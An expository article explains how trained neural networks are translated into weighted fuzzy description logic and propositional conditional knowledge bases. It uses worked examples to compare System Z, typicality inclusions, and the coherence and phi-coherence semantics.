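# Translating trained neural networks into description logic, and the limits of a naive propositional translation

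## What is being translated, and into what?

A neural network is a mathematical function whose adjustable numbers are set by training on examples. A knowledge base is a set of statements in a formal logic, from which a program can derive further statements by fixed rules. Researchers in knowledge representation, the branch of AI that works with such logics, look for ways to translate trained networks into knowledge bases, so that people can reason about the networks as well as run them. The idea goes back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described nets of neurons using a logical calculus.

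Giordano and Theseider Dupré (2020), in *Weighted defeasible knowledge bases and a multipreference semantics*, translated a trained network into a description logic (a kind of logic for classes of things) in which every statement carries a numerical weight and holds to some degree. Wilhelm, Hahn and Kern-Isberner (2024), in *Extraction of Conditional Belief Bases and the System Z Ranking Model*, adapted the scheme to translate the same kind of network into plain propositional rules without weights. They got wrong answers on a network of nine neurons and then proposed a more careful extraction.

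### The network

A neuron is a small formula. It takes the outputs y₁, …, yₙ of the neurons that feed into it (its parents), multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant β, the bias, and applies an activation function φ to the sum:

y = φ(β + w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ)

A higher output from a parent raises the neuron's output if the weight between them is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. All the networks below are already trained, so their weights and biases are fixed.

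The activation function is the logistic function, φ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). It increases with x and maps every real number to a value between 0 and 1. For example, φ(0) is 0.5, φ(2) is about 0.88 and φ(−2) is about 0.12. Gradient-based training cannot use a step function that jumps from 0 to 1, because its slope is 0 everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined. A step function would suit logic better, since every neuron would be either on or off. Neurons in practical networks instead take intermediate values, which any translation into logic has to handle.

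A multilayer perceptron arranges its neurons in layers. The input layer passes the input on unchanged, one or more hidden layers transform it, and the output layer returns the result. Each neuron sends its output to every neuron in the next layer and to no others. In the classification task that Wilhelm and colleagues consider, each output neuron stands for one class, and the network determines separately for each class whether the input belongs to it. For example, the input could be a patient's data and the classes could be therapies, more than one of which might suit the patient.

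The translation turns degrees into yes or no using a chosen tolerance factor τ, where 0 ≤ τ < 0.5. A neuron is active if its output is at least 1 − τ, inactive if its output is at most τ, and ambiguous in between. τ must be less than 0.5 because at τ = 0.5 a neuron with output exactly 0.5 would be both active and inactive. An input is in a class if the output neuron for that class is active, and not in it if the neuron is inactive. If the neuron is ambiguous, the input's membership is undecided.

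Their example network has three inputs, three hidden neurons and three outputs. In the names below, the first digit gives the layer and the second the position in it, both counted from 0, so N₀₀ is the first input and N₂₂ the last output. All biases are 0, and τ is 0.3. The weights are these:

| From | To first neuron of next layer | To second | To third |
|---|---|---|---|
| N₀₀ | −1.27 | 0.91 | −0.44 |
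| N₀₁ | 1.23 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| N₀₂ | −0.91 | −0.09 | 1.96 |
| N₁₀ | 1.62 | −0.96 | 1.31 |
| N₁₁ | −1.19 | 1.15 | 1.46 |
| N₁₂ | 0.14 | −1.18 | −0.14 |

Take the input (0.9, 0.8, 0.1). At τ = 0.3 the first two inputs are active and the third is inactive. The weighted sum at N₁₀ is −1.27 · 0.9 + 1.23 · 0.8 − 0.91 · 0.1 = −0.250, and φ(−0.250) is about 0.438. The other neurons work the same way, first the hidden layer, then the outputs:

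| Neuron | Weighted sum | Output | State at τ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N₁₀ | −0.250 | 0.438 | ambiguous |
| N₁₁ | 1.458 | 0.811 | active |
| N₁₂ | 0.016 | 0.504 | ambiguous |
| N₂₀ | −0.186 | 0.454 | ambiguous |
| N₂₁ | −0.082 | 0.479 | ambiguous |
| N₂₂ | 1.687 | 0.844 | active |

Only the last output is active, so the network assigns this input to the class of N₂₂ but does not determine whether it belongs to the other two classes. If τ were below about 0.156, the output of 0.844 would also count as ambiguous.

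At τ = 0.3, a neuron is active when its weighted sum reaches about 0.847 and inactive when the sum falls to −0.847 or lower. N₂₂ has a sum of 1.687, well above the active threshold, but 1.184 of that comes from a single parent, N₁₁. Without that contribution, the sum would be about 0.50 and the neuron would be ambiguous. The result here depends on the size of one weight, which is lost when a translation keeps only the sign.

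### Concepts, inclusions and roles

Description logics are logics for describing classes of things and the relations between them. People use them mainly to write ontologies, which are formal vocabularies of a subject such as medicine. The W3C's Web Ontology Language, OWL, is based on them. *A Description Logic Primer* (Krötzsch, Simančík and Horrocks, 2012) uses family relationships to introduce their basic parts: individuals, such as Julia and John; concepts, such as Mother and Parent, which stand for sets of individuals; and roles, such as parentOf, which stand for relations between two individuals.

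An inclusion relates two concepts. For example, Mother ⊑ Parent means that every mother is a parent. Together with the assertion Mother(julia), it implies Parent(julia). Concepts can also be combined into more complex ones. Female ⊓ Parent is the set of individuals who are both female and parents, Mother ⊔ Father is the set of individuals who are mothers or fathers, and ¬Married is the set of individuals who are not married. Two further constructions use roles. ∃parentOf.Female is the set of people with at least one daughter, and ∀parentOf.Female is the set of people whose children are all female, including people with no children.

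The logic with exactly these constructions is called ALC. *The Probabilistic Description Logic BALC* (2020) notes that ALC is the smallest description logic closed under "and", "or" and "not". Its boolean fragment is ALC without roles.

Description logic statements get their meaning from interpretations. An interpretation consists of a non-empty set of individuals, called the domain, and an assignment that maps each concept name to a subset of the domain and each role name to a set of pairs of individuals. The inclusion C ⊑ D holds in an interpretation if the set for C is a subset of the set for D. A knowledge base entails a statement if the statement holds in every interpretation in which the whole knowledge base holds. A knowledge base normally leaves much about the world unspecified, so an entailed statement must hold however the rest is filled in.

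When a multilayer perceptron is translated, each input to the network becomes an individual and each neuron becomes a concept. An input belongs to the concept if it activates the neuron. The translation does not relate one input to another, so the boolean fragment of description logic is enough. However, yes-or-no membership does not fit a neuron that outputs a value such as 0.844.

### Degrees of truth

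Fuzzy description logics replace yes or no with a number between 0 and 1. *Description Logics with Fuzzy Concrete Domains* (2012) motivates them with everyday words such as "hot", "large" and "thick", which cannot be defined precisely. Logicians did not invent these logics for neural networks. A fuzzy interpretation gives each individual a degree of membership in each concept, and each pair of individuals a degree to which each role relates them.

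The connectives then have to become operations on numbers, and there is more than one reasonable choice. In Gödel logic, "and" takes the smaller of two degrees and "or" takes the larger. "If a then b" has degree 1 when a is no greater than b, and degree b otherwise. The degree of an inclusion C ⊑ D is the lowest degree of "if C then D" across all individuals.

*A preferential interpretation of MultiLayer Perceptrons in a conditional logic with typicality* (Alviano, Bartoli and colleagues, including Giordano and Theseider Dupré, 2023) gives an example that calculates the degree to which the inclusion "people with a tall parent are tall" holds. Bob is tall to degree 0.8. His parents are Mary, tall to degree 0.5, and Tom, tall to degree 0.9. Nobody else in the example has parents. Bob has a tall parent to degree 0.9, the higher of his parents' degrees. For Bob the implication runs from 0.9 to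 0.8, and because 0.9 is greater, its value is 0.8. For everyone else the degree of having a tall parent is 0, so the implication holds to degree 1. The inclusion holds to the lowest of these values, 0.8. This interpretation therefore satisfies an axiom that requires the inclusion to hold to at least degree 0.7, but not one that requires at least 0.9.

The result depends on the choice of operations. Łukasiewicz logic, another standard system, computes "if a then b" as the smaller of 1 and 1 − a + b, which gives 0.9 for the same family. A statement about degrees therefore means little without a specified fuzzy logic.

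When concept membership can have degrees, a logistic neuron can be translated without rounding its output or using a tolerance factor. For example, the input (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) belongs to the concept N₁₁ to degree 0.811 and to N₂₂ to degree 0.844.

### Typicality

A fuzzy inclusion still applies to every individual, so a single exception can reduce its degree to 0. Suppose a university has a full-time undergraduate who is a student to degree 1 and young to degree 0.9, a part-timer who is a student to degree 0.6 and young to degree 0.7, and a retired man who sits in on lectures and is a student to degree 0.2 and young to degree 0. The inclusion Student ⊑ Young holds to a high degree for the first two. For the retired man, the implication from 0.2 to 0 has value 0, so the whole inclusion has degree 0.

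A typicality inclusion T(Student) ⊑ Young is weaker. It means "typical students are young" and allows exceptions. Alviano and colleagues order the individuals separately for each concept C, by their degree of membership in C. The typical Cs are those with the highest degree, provided that it is above 0. Their degree in T(C) is the same as their degree in C, and everyone else's is 0. At the university, only the undergraduate is a typical student. She belongs to T(Student) to degree 1 and to Young to degree 0.9, while the two others belong to T(Student) to degree 0, so T(Student) ⊑ Young holds to degree 0.9.

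In the earlier versions of this logic, typicality itself was two-valued. Giordano and Theseider Dupré already used a separate typicality order for each concept, so one person can be more typical than another as a student but less typical as an employee.

Typicality does not pass down from a class to its subclasses. Every penguin is a bird, but a typical penguin need not be a typical bird, so Penguin ⊑ Bird does not imply T(Penguin) ⊑ T(Bird). This restriction is desirable because it blocks harmful conclusions, but it also blocks some harmless ones. For example, "typical birds fly" does not imply that typical yellow birds fly, although colour is irrelevant to flight. Giordano and Theseider Dupré strengthen the logic by attaching a positive or negative weight to each typicality inclusion. The translation will take these weights from the trained network.

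In the network, the typical members of N₂₂'s class are the inputs in some chosen set that give N₂₂ its highest output. A statement T(N₂₂) ⊑ N₁₁ is then about how active N₁₁ is on those inputs.

### Conditionals and System Z

The propositional translation drops degrees and weights but keeps the idea of a rule with exceptions. A conditional (B|A) means "if A, then usually B", where A and B are ordinary propositional formulas. A finite set of conditionals forms a belief base. A possible world makes every basic proposition true or false. It verifies the conditional if A and B are both true, and falsifies it if A is true and B is false. If A is false, the conditional does not apply.

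Exceptions are possible because worlds differ in plausibility. A ranking function assigns each world a rank of 0, 1, 2 and so on, or infinity if the world is impossible. Higher ranks are more surprising, and at least one world must have rank 0. The rank of a formula is the lowest rank among the worlds in which it is true. A ranking function accepts (B|A) if "A and B" has a strictly lower rank than "A and not B". So "birds usually fly" can hold even if some birds are flightless, as long as the most plausible flightless bird is more surprising than the most plausible flying bird.

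Many ranking functions accept a given belief base. System Z, which Judea Pearl introduced in 1990, picks one of them by sorting the conditionals from general to specific. A set of conditionals tolerates one of its members if some world verifies that member and falsifies nothing in the set. The conditionals that the full set tolerates form layer 0. Removing them and repeating the test on the rest gives layer 1, and so on until none are left. If none of the remaining conditionals pass the test at some step, the belief base is inconsistent and no ranking function accepts all of it, as with "birds usually fly" and "birds usually do not fly". Otherwise, a world that falsifies nothing gets rank 0, and any other world gets 1 plus the highest layer number among the conditionals it falsifies.

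The standard example has three rules: penguins are usually birds, (b|p); birds usually fly, (f|b); penguins usually do not fly, (¬f|p). The bird rule passes the first test, because a flying bird that is not a penguin verifies it and the two penguin rules do not apply to such a bird. The rule (b|p) fails. To verify it a world needs a penguin that is a bird; if this bird flies, it breaks the third rule, and if it does not, it breaks the second. The rule (¬f|p) fails as well, since a flightless penguin is either a bird, against (f|b), or not a bird, against (b|p). So (f|b) alone makes up layer 0. With it out of the way, a flightless penguin that is a bird verifies both remaining rules, and they form layer 1. The ranks follow:

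| Penguin | Bird | Flies | Rules broken | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | yes | none | 0 |
| no | no | yes | none | 0 |
| no | no | no | none | 0 |
| no | yes | no | birds fly | 1 |
| yes | yes | no | birds fly | 1 |
| yes | yes | yes | penguins do not fly | 2 |
| yes | no | no | penguins are birds | 2 |
| yes | no | yes | both penguin rules | 2 |

The ranking accepts all three rules. For birds in general, flying has rank 0 and not flying has rank 1. For penguins, not flying has rank 1 and flying has rank 2. The ranking also accepts a fourth rule, that a penguin that is a bird usually does not fly, since not flying has rank 1 and flying has rank 2 in that case. Komo and Beierle (2020), in *Nonmonotonic Inferences with Qualitative Conditionals based on Preferred Structures on Worlds*, include this fourth rule in their belief base and get the same eight ranks.

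System Z ranks a situation by the worst rule it breaks, regardless of how many others it breaks. If we add "birds usually have wings" to the three rules, it joins layer 0, and we would expect penguins to have wings. But a flightless penguin already breaks a rule in layer 0, so its rank is 1, and a flightless penguin without wings has the same rank because the second rule it breaks is in the same layer. System Z therefore draws no conclusion about whether penguins have wings. Logicians call this the drowning problem, and Komo and Beierle designed an alternative partly to avoid it. Because System Z registers only the worst violation, it is poorly suited to describing a neuron, which adds up many influences.

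To apply this to a network, Wilhelm and colleagues turn each neuron into a basic proposition that is true when the neuron is active and false when it is inactive. Conditionals then link neurons, and the naive version creates one conditional for each connection. The nine neurons of the example give 2⁹ = 512 possible worlds. Each world makes every proposition either true or false, so it cannot represent a neuron as ambiguous. The input (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) leaves four neurons ambiguous and fixes only the other five propositions, which makes it consistent with 2⁴ = 16 worlds.

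### When a translation is faithful

A translation is sound if every conclusion of the knowledge base agrees with the network. For the input above, a sound propositional knowledge base may yield "N₂₂ is active" or nothing about N₂₂, but it must not yield "N₂₂ is inactive". It also must not yield "N₂₀ is active", because N₂₀ is ambiguous in the network. A translation is complete if every result of the network follows from the knowledge base, so a complete translation must yield "N₂₂ is active". In the fuzzy setting, the result is a degree, here 0.844, and the comparison is between numbers.

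Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. An empty belief base is sound because System Z then gives every world rank 0 and accepts only what logic alone guarantees. In classical logic, a contradictory knowledge base entails everything, so it is complete but useless. A useful translation needs soundness and at least a fair degree of completeness.

Such a knowledge base is useful because running a network gives information about only one input at a time. For example, the computation above confirms for a single input that N₂₂ is active whenever N₀₀ and N₀₁ are active and N₀₂ is inactive. Testing a full grid of three inputs in steps of 0.01 takes 1,030,301 runs and leaves the values between grid points untested, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A proof from a sound knowledge base would establish the claim for all inputs. If no proof exists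 and the knowledge base is complete, the claim is false of the network. If the knowledge base is incomplete, the claim could still be true or false.

Alviano and colleagues also use model checking, which takes less computation. They record how active each neuron is on a finite set of inputs, treat the record as a fuzzy interpretation, and check whether a given typicality inclusion holds in it. This requires no proof, but the result covers only the recorded inputs. Entailment from a knowledge base extends beyond those inputs, but whether its conclusions hold for the network depends on how well the knowledge base represents it.

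## How does a trained network become a description logic knowledge base?

Giordano and Theseider Dupré released their construction as a preprint in December 2020 and published it at JELIA, a European conference on logic in AI, in May 2021. It turns each neuron into a concept and each connection between two neurons into a typicality inclusion with that connection's trained weight. A knowledge base about people is an easier first example, and its scoring works the same way.

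### Scoring the members of a concept

Their example gives three weighted inclusions for the concept Employee:

| Inclusion | Weight |
|---|---|
| T(Employee) ⊑ Young | −50 |
| T(Employee) ⊑ ∃hasBoss.Employee | 100 |
| T(Employee) ⊑ ∃hasClasses.⊤ | −70 |

The symbol ⊤ stands for the concept that everything belongs to, so ∃hasClasses.⊤ is the set of people who have classes of any kind. A positive weight makes a property plausible for an employee and a negative weight makes it implausible, so employees normally have a boss and are unlikely to be young or have classes.

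Each employee's score W is the sum of the weights of the properties they have. Anyone who is not an employee has a score of −∞. An employee with a higher score is more typical than one with a lower score.

Tom and Bob are employees who are not young. Tom has classes but no boss, while Bob has a boss but no classes. Under the listed weights, Tom scores −70 and Bob scores 100. Giordano and Theseider Dupré also give −70 for Tom but 30 for Bob, which would be the score of an employee with both a boss and classes (100 − 70). The slip does not affect their conclusion, since Bob is the more typical employee with either score.

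An inclusion in a weighted knowledge base does not have to be true. In most logics of typicality, a knowledge base that contains T(C) ⊑ D rules out every interpretation in which some typical C is not a D. Here the inclusion only contributes its weight to a score, and the typical employees are those with the highest score. If all the employees in an interpretation are young, the typical ones are young too, despite the weight of −50.

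### Combining the preferences of several concepts

Each concept has its own score, and the orders for different concepts can conflict. The same knowledge base has three inclusions for Student, with weights of 90 for being young, 80 for having classes and −30 for having a scholarship. Suppose that Tom and Bob are also students, and that there is a third employed student, Ann, who is not young but has a boss and classes. None of the three has a scholarship.

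| | Boss | Classes | Score as employee | Score as student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | no | yes | −70 | 80 |
| Bob | yes | no | 100 | 0 |
| Ann | yes | yes | 30 | 80 |

Bob is the most typical employee of the three and the least typical student. *From Common Sense Reasoning to Neural Network Models through Multiple Preferences* (Giordano, Gliozzi and Theseider Dupré, 2021) uses a conflict of this kind to explain why the logic needs a further order. To find out whether typical employed students have a boss, we need to know who the typical employed students are, and we can't determine that from either score alone.

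The simplest solution is a Pareto combination, in which one individual is globally preferred to another if it is at least as typical for every concept under consideration and more typical for at least one. Ann is globally preferred to Tom because she is a more typical employee and an equally typical student. Bob is not comparable with either of them. Ann and Bob are the typical employed students, because no other employed student is preferred to them. Both have a boss, so "typical employed students have a boss" holds. "Typical employed students have classes" fails because of Bob. A more refined combination gives priority to the more specific concept, such as PhdStudent over Student.

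No ranking function can reproduce this order. It would have to give Bob the same rank as both Ann and Tom, although Ann is strictly preferred to Tom. This affects which inferences hold. Suppose Bob and Tom wear glasses and Ann does not. Typical employed students have a boss, and one of them, Bob, wears glasses. A ranking function would then guarantee that typical employed students with glasses have a boss. The Pareto order does not guarantee this. Among employed students with glasses, nobody is preferred to Tom, so he counts as typical, but he has no boss. The rule that fails here is called rational monotonicity, and Giordano and Theseider Dupré note that their entailment does not necessarily satisfy it.

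### Scores with degrees

If membership comes in degrees, each weight is multiplied by the degree to which the individual has the property. Alviano and colleagues work through an example with two birds, Reddy and Opus. Their inclusions for Bird have weights of 20 for flying, 50 for having wings and 50 for having feathers. For Penguin, the weights are 100 for being a bird, −70 for flying and 50 for being black. Reddy is red, has wings and feathers, flies, and is a bird to degree 1. Opus has wings and feathers, does not fly, is black to degree 0.8 and is a bird to degree 0.8.

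As a bird, Reddy scores 20 + 50 + 50 = 120 and Opus scores 50 + 50 = 100. As a penguin, Reddy scores 100 − 70 = 30 and Opus scores 0.8 · 100 + 0.8 · 50 = 120. So Reddy is the more typical bird and Opus is the more typical penguin, as long as both are penguins to a degree above 0.

In this example, Bird has inclusions of its own, and being a bird also raises a penguin's score. If Opus had no wings, his score as a bird would drop from 100 to 50. Assuming that his degree of membership in Bird drops with that score, his score as a penguin drops too. A penguin with wings is therefore more typical than an otherwise identical penguin without them. System Z misses this distinction because of the drowning problem. Wings affect Bird and Bird affects Penguin, much as an input neuron affects a hidden neuron and the hidden neuron affects an output.

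### From connections to inclusions

To translate a network, take each neuron k that has parents. Call its concept C_k. For each parent j, with concept C_j and a connection of weight w_kj, add this inclusion to the knowledge base:

T(C_k) ⊑ C_j, with weight w_kj

Nothing else goes in. The knowledge base has no strict inclusions and no assertions about individuals. Input neurons have concepts but no inclusions of their own, since they have no parents. The network with nine neurons has nine concepts and 18 inclusions, three for each hidden or output neuron. For the hidden neuron N₁₁ and the output neuron N₂₂ they are:

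| Inclusions for N₁₁ | Weight | Inclusions for N₂₂ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| T(N₁₁) ⊑ N₀₀ | 0.91 | T(N₂₂) ⊑ N₁₀ | 1.31 |
| T(N₁₁) ⊑ N₀₁ | 0.81 | T(N₂₂) ⊑ N₁₁ | 1.46 |
| T(N₁₁) ⊑ N₀₂ | −0.09 | T(N₂₂) ⊑ N₁₂ | −0.14 |

An input x again belongs to a concept C_j to a degree C_j(x) equal to the neuron's output, so its score for C_k is

W_k(x) = Σ w_kj · C_j(x), summed over the parents j of k,

provided that C_k(x) is above 0, which always holds for a logistic neuron. This is the weighted sum that the neuron computes anyway, without the bias. An input is a more typical C_k than another if it gives neuron k a larger weighted sum.

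Compare the input a = (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) with b = (0, 1, 0). For N₁₁, a scores 1.458, its weighted sum from before, while b scores only 0.81. To get the scores for N₂₂ we need the degrees of both inputs in all three hidden concepts:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Degree in N₁₀ | 0.438 | 0.774 |
| Degree in N₁₁ | 0.811 | 0.692 |
| Degree in N₁₂ | 0.504 | 0.567 |
| Score W for N₂₂ | 1.687 | 1.945 |
| Degree in N₂₂ | 0.844 | 0.875 |

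So a is the more typical N₁₁ and b is the more typical N₂₂, even though N₁₁ has the largest weight of N₂₂'s properties. The lower degree of b in N₁₁ reduces its N₂₂ score by about 0.17, but its higher degree in N₁₀ adds about 0.44. The typicality order of a and b is reversed between the two neurons, just as the order of Tom and Bob is reversed between Employee and Student.

A nonzero bias would not change the order, because it adds the same constant to the weighted sum for every input. It does affect the output, so Alviano and colleagues add an extra input fixed at 1, with the bias as its weight.

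### Why the inclusion points backwards

The signal travels from N₁₁ to N₂₂, but the inclusion runs from N₂₂ to N₁₁. This follows the original definition, which puts the receiving neuron on the left. The later restatements in Giordano and Theseider Dupré, in *Opening the Black-box* (a short summary of the results), and in *An ASP approach for reasoning on neural networks* (2022) do the same. Wilhelm and colleagues describe the scheme the other way round, writing a connection from neuron i to neuron j as T(C_i) ⊑ C_j.

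The order matters because the score for a concept uses the inclusions with that concept on the left. With the receiving neuron on the left, the inclusions for N₂₂ carry the weights of its incoming connections, which determine its output. If the inclusions were reversed, the score for N₁₁ would combine the outputs of its three children, a sum that the network never computes. The output neurons would have no inclusions of their own, so the knowledge base would lack the information one most wants about a classifier, which is what makes an input typical of a class.

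Read as a rule of thumb, T(N₂₂) ⊑ N₁₁ means that inputs that strongly activate N₂₂ tend to activate N₁₁. Wilhelm and colleagues call such rules, which can be used to infer a likely cause from an effect, abductive. If a neuron is active, its positive influences must have outweighed its negative ones (apart from the bias), so it is plausible that parents with positive weights were active and parents with negative weights were not.

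Chaining these rules would be wrong because each weight in the knowledge base describes one connection, and the effect of an early neuron on a later one depends on all the paths between them. Typical N₂₂s are not necessarily N₀₀s, even though N₂₂ has a positive weight for N₁₁ and N₁₁ has a positive weight for N₀₀. Of the two inputs, b is the more typical N₂₂, and it belongs to N₀₀ to degree 0. N₀₀ also acts on N₂₂ through N₁₀, which has a weight of −1.27 for N₀₀, so setting N₀₀ to 0 allows N₁₀ to become more active.

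### The interpretation and the knowledge base

The construction produces a knowledge base and a separate interpretation. The knowledge base is built from the weights and requires no inputs. The interpretation, used for model checking, records the network's activations on a finite set of inputs, such as the training set. These inputs form its domain, and it can be built without looking at the weights. For a network with cycles, whose neurons feed back into one another, Giordano and Theseider Dupré assume that the network settles into a stable state on each input and record the outputs in that state.

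They define a two-valued and a fuzzy interpretation. In the two-valued one, an input belongs to C_k if the output of neuron k is anything other than 0, and a higher output makes the input more typical of C_k. This works badly for logistic neurons, whose output is never exactly 0. Every input then belongs to every hidden and output concept, and an inclusion such as T(N₂₂) ⊑ N₁₀ holds trivially. Giordano and Theseider Dupré mention 0.5 as another possible boundary. With that boundary, a and b both belong to N₁₁ and N₂₂, but only b belongs to N₁₀.

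The result also depends on which neurons contribute to the global preference, because the two-valued version uses that preference to determine the typical members of every concept. For example, suppose the network and inputs are fixed, the domain contains only a and b, and the boundary is 0.5. If only N₂₂ contributes, b is the only typical N₂₂, and T(N₂₂) ⊑ N₁₀ is true. If N₁₁ also contributes, a and b are not comparable, so both are typical N₂₂s, and the inclusion is false because a is not in N₁₀. Any report of a typicality property from a two-valued interpretation therefore has to include the chosen neurons.

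The fuzzy interpretation uses the outputs as degrees of membership, so it needs no boundary. The fuzzy connectives determine the degrees for a compound concept, and those degrees order its members, so the logic needs no global preference either. For example, Gödel's "and" takes the smaller of two degrees, so a belongs to N₁₁ ⊓ N₂₂ to degree 0.811 and b to degree 0.692. The typical member is therefore a, whereas the Pareto order over N₁₁ and N₂₂ does not rank either input above the other. However, someone still has to choose the connectives.

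In the fuzzy interpretation, the recorded activation C_k(x) equals φ(W_k(x)) for every input x and every neuron k with parents, when the bias is 0. Since the logistic function φ is increasing, ordering the inputs by activation gives the same result as ordering them by W_k(x), the score computed from the weights in the knowledge base. Giordano and Theseider Dupré use this to prove that the interpretation is a model of the knowledge base for any finite set of inputs. The coherent, faithful and φ-coherent versions of the semantics differ in how closely degrees and scores must match.

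The knowledge base has inclusions only between neighbouring layers, but the interpretation can be used to check any pair or combination of neurons. Giordano and Theseider Dupré give an example from Geoffrey Hinton's network for family relations, which takes a person and a relationship and returns a second person. One could ask whether T(Old₁ ⊓ Husband) ⊑ Old₂ holds, that is, whether the second person is normally old if the first is old and the relationship is "husband". Husband is an input neuron and Old₁ is a hidden one. The question makes sense only because people have worked out what Old₁ responds to, which nobody has done for most hidden neurons. The translation gives N₁₁ a name and a list of weighted properties, but it does not explain what N₁₁ means. It also turns a network with a million connections into a list of a million inclusions.

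### A description logic without roles

In the translation of Hinton's network, "husband" is a concept, the class of inputs that encode a question about a husband. In an ordinary ontology, it would be a role, a relation between two people. Here, the people are only part of what an input encodes. The translation of a network needs no roles, unlike the employee example, which needs hasBoss and hasClasses.

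Without roles, little specific to description logic remains. A two-valued interpretation then describes an individual completely by the concepts it belongs to, and this description is a possible world in the propositional sense. A strict inclusion C ⊑ D amounts to the formula "if C then D", true in every such world. The construction adds typicality, weights and degrees to propositional logic. Typicality already has a propositional counterpart, since T(C) ⊑ D corresponds to the conditional (D|C). A translation into plain conditionals therefore loses only the weights and degrees, but the scores for N₁₁ and N₂₂ depend on both.

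## How much of the network does the knowledge base determine?

The weighted inclusions for N₂₂ specify its three parents and their weights but not its activation function, so they don't determine the output for a given score. How much follows from them depends on which interpretations count as models of the knowledge base. A stricter condition admits fewer models, so more statements hold in all of them. In the 2024 *International Journal of Approximate Reasoning* version of their paper, Alviano and colleagues compare three such conditions: faithfulness, coherence and φ-coherence.

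### Three ways to connect degrees with scores

Each condition relates C(x), the degree to which an individual x belongs to a concept C, to W(x), the score that x gets from the weighted inclusions for C. It applies to every concept with such inclusions and to all individuals x and y.

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Faithful | If C(x) > C(y), then W(x) > W(y) |
| Coherent | C(x) > C(y) exactly when W(x) > W(y) |
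| φ-coherent | C(x) = φ(w₁D₁(x) + w₂D₂(x) + …), where the Ds are the properties in the inclusions for C and the ws are their weights |

In the example of the two birds, Reddy scores 30 as a penguin and Opus scores 120. Alviano and colleagues suppose that Reddy is a penguin to degree 0.2 and Opus to degree 0.8. For this concept and these two birds, the degrees are both faithful and coherent. If Reddy were a penguin to degree 0.9, faithfulness would fail, because the bird with the lower score would have the higher degree. If both were penguins to degree 0.5, the degrees would be faithful but not coherent, because coherence requires different scores to have different degrees.

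φ-coherence is much more demanding. With the logistic function, Reddy's score of 30 would make him a penguin to degree φ(30), which is within a trillionth of 1. No other single function would fit the example either. Opus as a penguin and Reddy as a bird both score 120, but their degrees are 0.8 and 1. Alviano and colleagues allow a different function for each concept, which avoids this conflict.

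Every coherent model is faithful, because coherence includes the faithfulness condition. If φ is strictly increasing, a higher score always gives a higher degree, and a higher degree always comes from a higher score, so every φ-coherent model is coherent. If φ never decreases but has flat stretches, two different scores can produce the same degree, so a φ-coherent model is still faithful but may not be coherent.

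### Why the network's interpretation is a coherent model

Giordano and Theseider Dupré introduced coherence and proved that the fuzzy interpretation of a network satisfies it if the activation functions are strictly increasing and have values in (0, 1], that is, above 0 and at most 1. The proof takes any finite set of inputs and any neuron k with parents:

1. The degrees are the neurons' outputs, so C_k(x) = φ(W_k(x)) for every input x, where the score includes the bias. All outputs are above 0, so no score is −∞.
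2. Suppose C_k(x) > C_k(x′) for two inputs x and x′. Then φ(W_k(x)) > φ(W_k(x′)). If W_k(x) were less than or equal to W_k(x′), the increasing function φ could not give x the higher value. So W_k(x) > W_k(x′).
3. Conversely, suppose W_k(x) > W_k(x′). Since φ is strictly increasing, φ(W_k(x)) > φ(W_k(x′)), and so C_k(x) > C_k(x′).

Steps 2 and 3 together define coherence. If φ is constant on some intervals, step 3 fails but step 2 still holds, so only faithfulness is guaranteed. Giordano and Theseider Dupré treat such functions separately, under the name "weak coherence".

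The 2024 version drops the requirement that the values be above 0. The requirement is redundant there, because a strictly increasing function from the real numbers to [0, 1] never reaches 0. If it did, a smaller argument would have to give a negative value.

### What coherence leaves open

Step 1 contains the exact output of the neuron, and the next two steps discard everything about it except the order. Coherence therefore depends only on comparisons between individuals, so any degrees are coherent in an interpretation with a single individual. For example, the input (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) could then belong to N₂₂ to degree 0.01 instead of 0.844.

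Two neurons can compute different functions even when their orders agree, as in the following example, which comes from neither paper. Both neurons are logistic and have the same two inputs, each with weight 10. One has a bias of −15 and computes AND, while the other has a bias of −5 and computes OR.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | 10x₁ + 10x₂ | AND output | OR output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.0000003 | 0.007 |
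| (1, 0) | 10 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| (0, 1) | 10 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| (1, 1) | 20 | 0.993 | 0.9999997 |

The two neurons order all inputs identically, including those with values between 0 and 1. Including the biases in the scores would not distinguish them, because a bias never changes the order. If we swap the two output columns, we get another coherent model of the same knowledge base. AND ⊑ OR holds to degree 1 in the network, because the AND neuron's output is never higher than the OR neuron's. But it fails at (1, 0) in the swapped model, so the knowledge base does not coherently entail the inclusion.

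In a deeper network, coherence does not even determine the order. In the network with nine neurons, b = (0, 1, 0) is a more typical N₂₂ than a = (0.9, 0.8, 0.1). Suppose we replace the activation function of N₁₀ with φ(x − 5), where φ is the logistic function. The new function is also strictly increasing with values between 0 and 1, and the weights stay the same.

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Degree in N₁₀, original function | 0.438 | 0.774 |
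| Score for N₂₂, original function | 1.687 | 1.945 |
| Degree in N₁₀, new function | 0.005 | 0.023 |
| Score for N₂₂, new function | 1.121 | 0.961 |

N₁₀ still ranks the two inputs in the same order, but it now contributes almost nothing to N₂₂, and a becomes the more typical N₂₂. Both versions of the network give coherent models of the same 18 inclusions, so the inclusions do not determine which input N₂₂ responds to more strongly.

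Giordano and Theseider Dupré point out that the knowledge base fits every network with the same weights and any increasing activation functions with values in (0, 1], and therefore does not characterise the original network logically. Coherent entailment is still sound, since its conclusions hold for all of these networks, but it is far from complete, because a property of one network follows only if all the others share it.

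### φ-coherence determines every output

With φ-coherence, the match between network and knowledge base works in both directions. Alviano and colleagues prove that a network's interpretation on any finite set of inputs is a φ-coherent model of its knowledge base. This is the equation in step 1 of the proof above, and it requires outputs between 0 and 1 but not an increasing function. They also prove the converse, that each individual in any φ-coherent model corresponds to a state of the network. If we take the individual's degrees as the outputs of the neurons, every neuron with parents satisfies its equation.

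For example, suppose an individual in some φ-coherent model belongs to the three input concepts of the running network to degrees 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. Its degree in N₁₀ must then be φ(−0.250), or 0.438. The hidden degrees determine the output degrees, so its degree in N₂₂ must be 0.844. The input degrees determine all the others in this way if the network has no cycles. In a network with cycles, each individual corresponds to a stable state, and one input may have several stable states.

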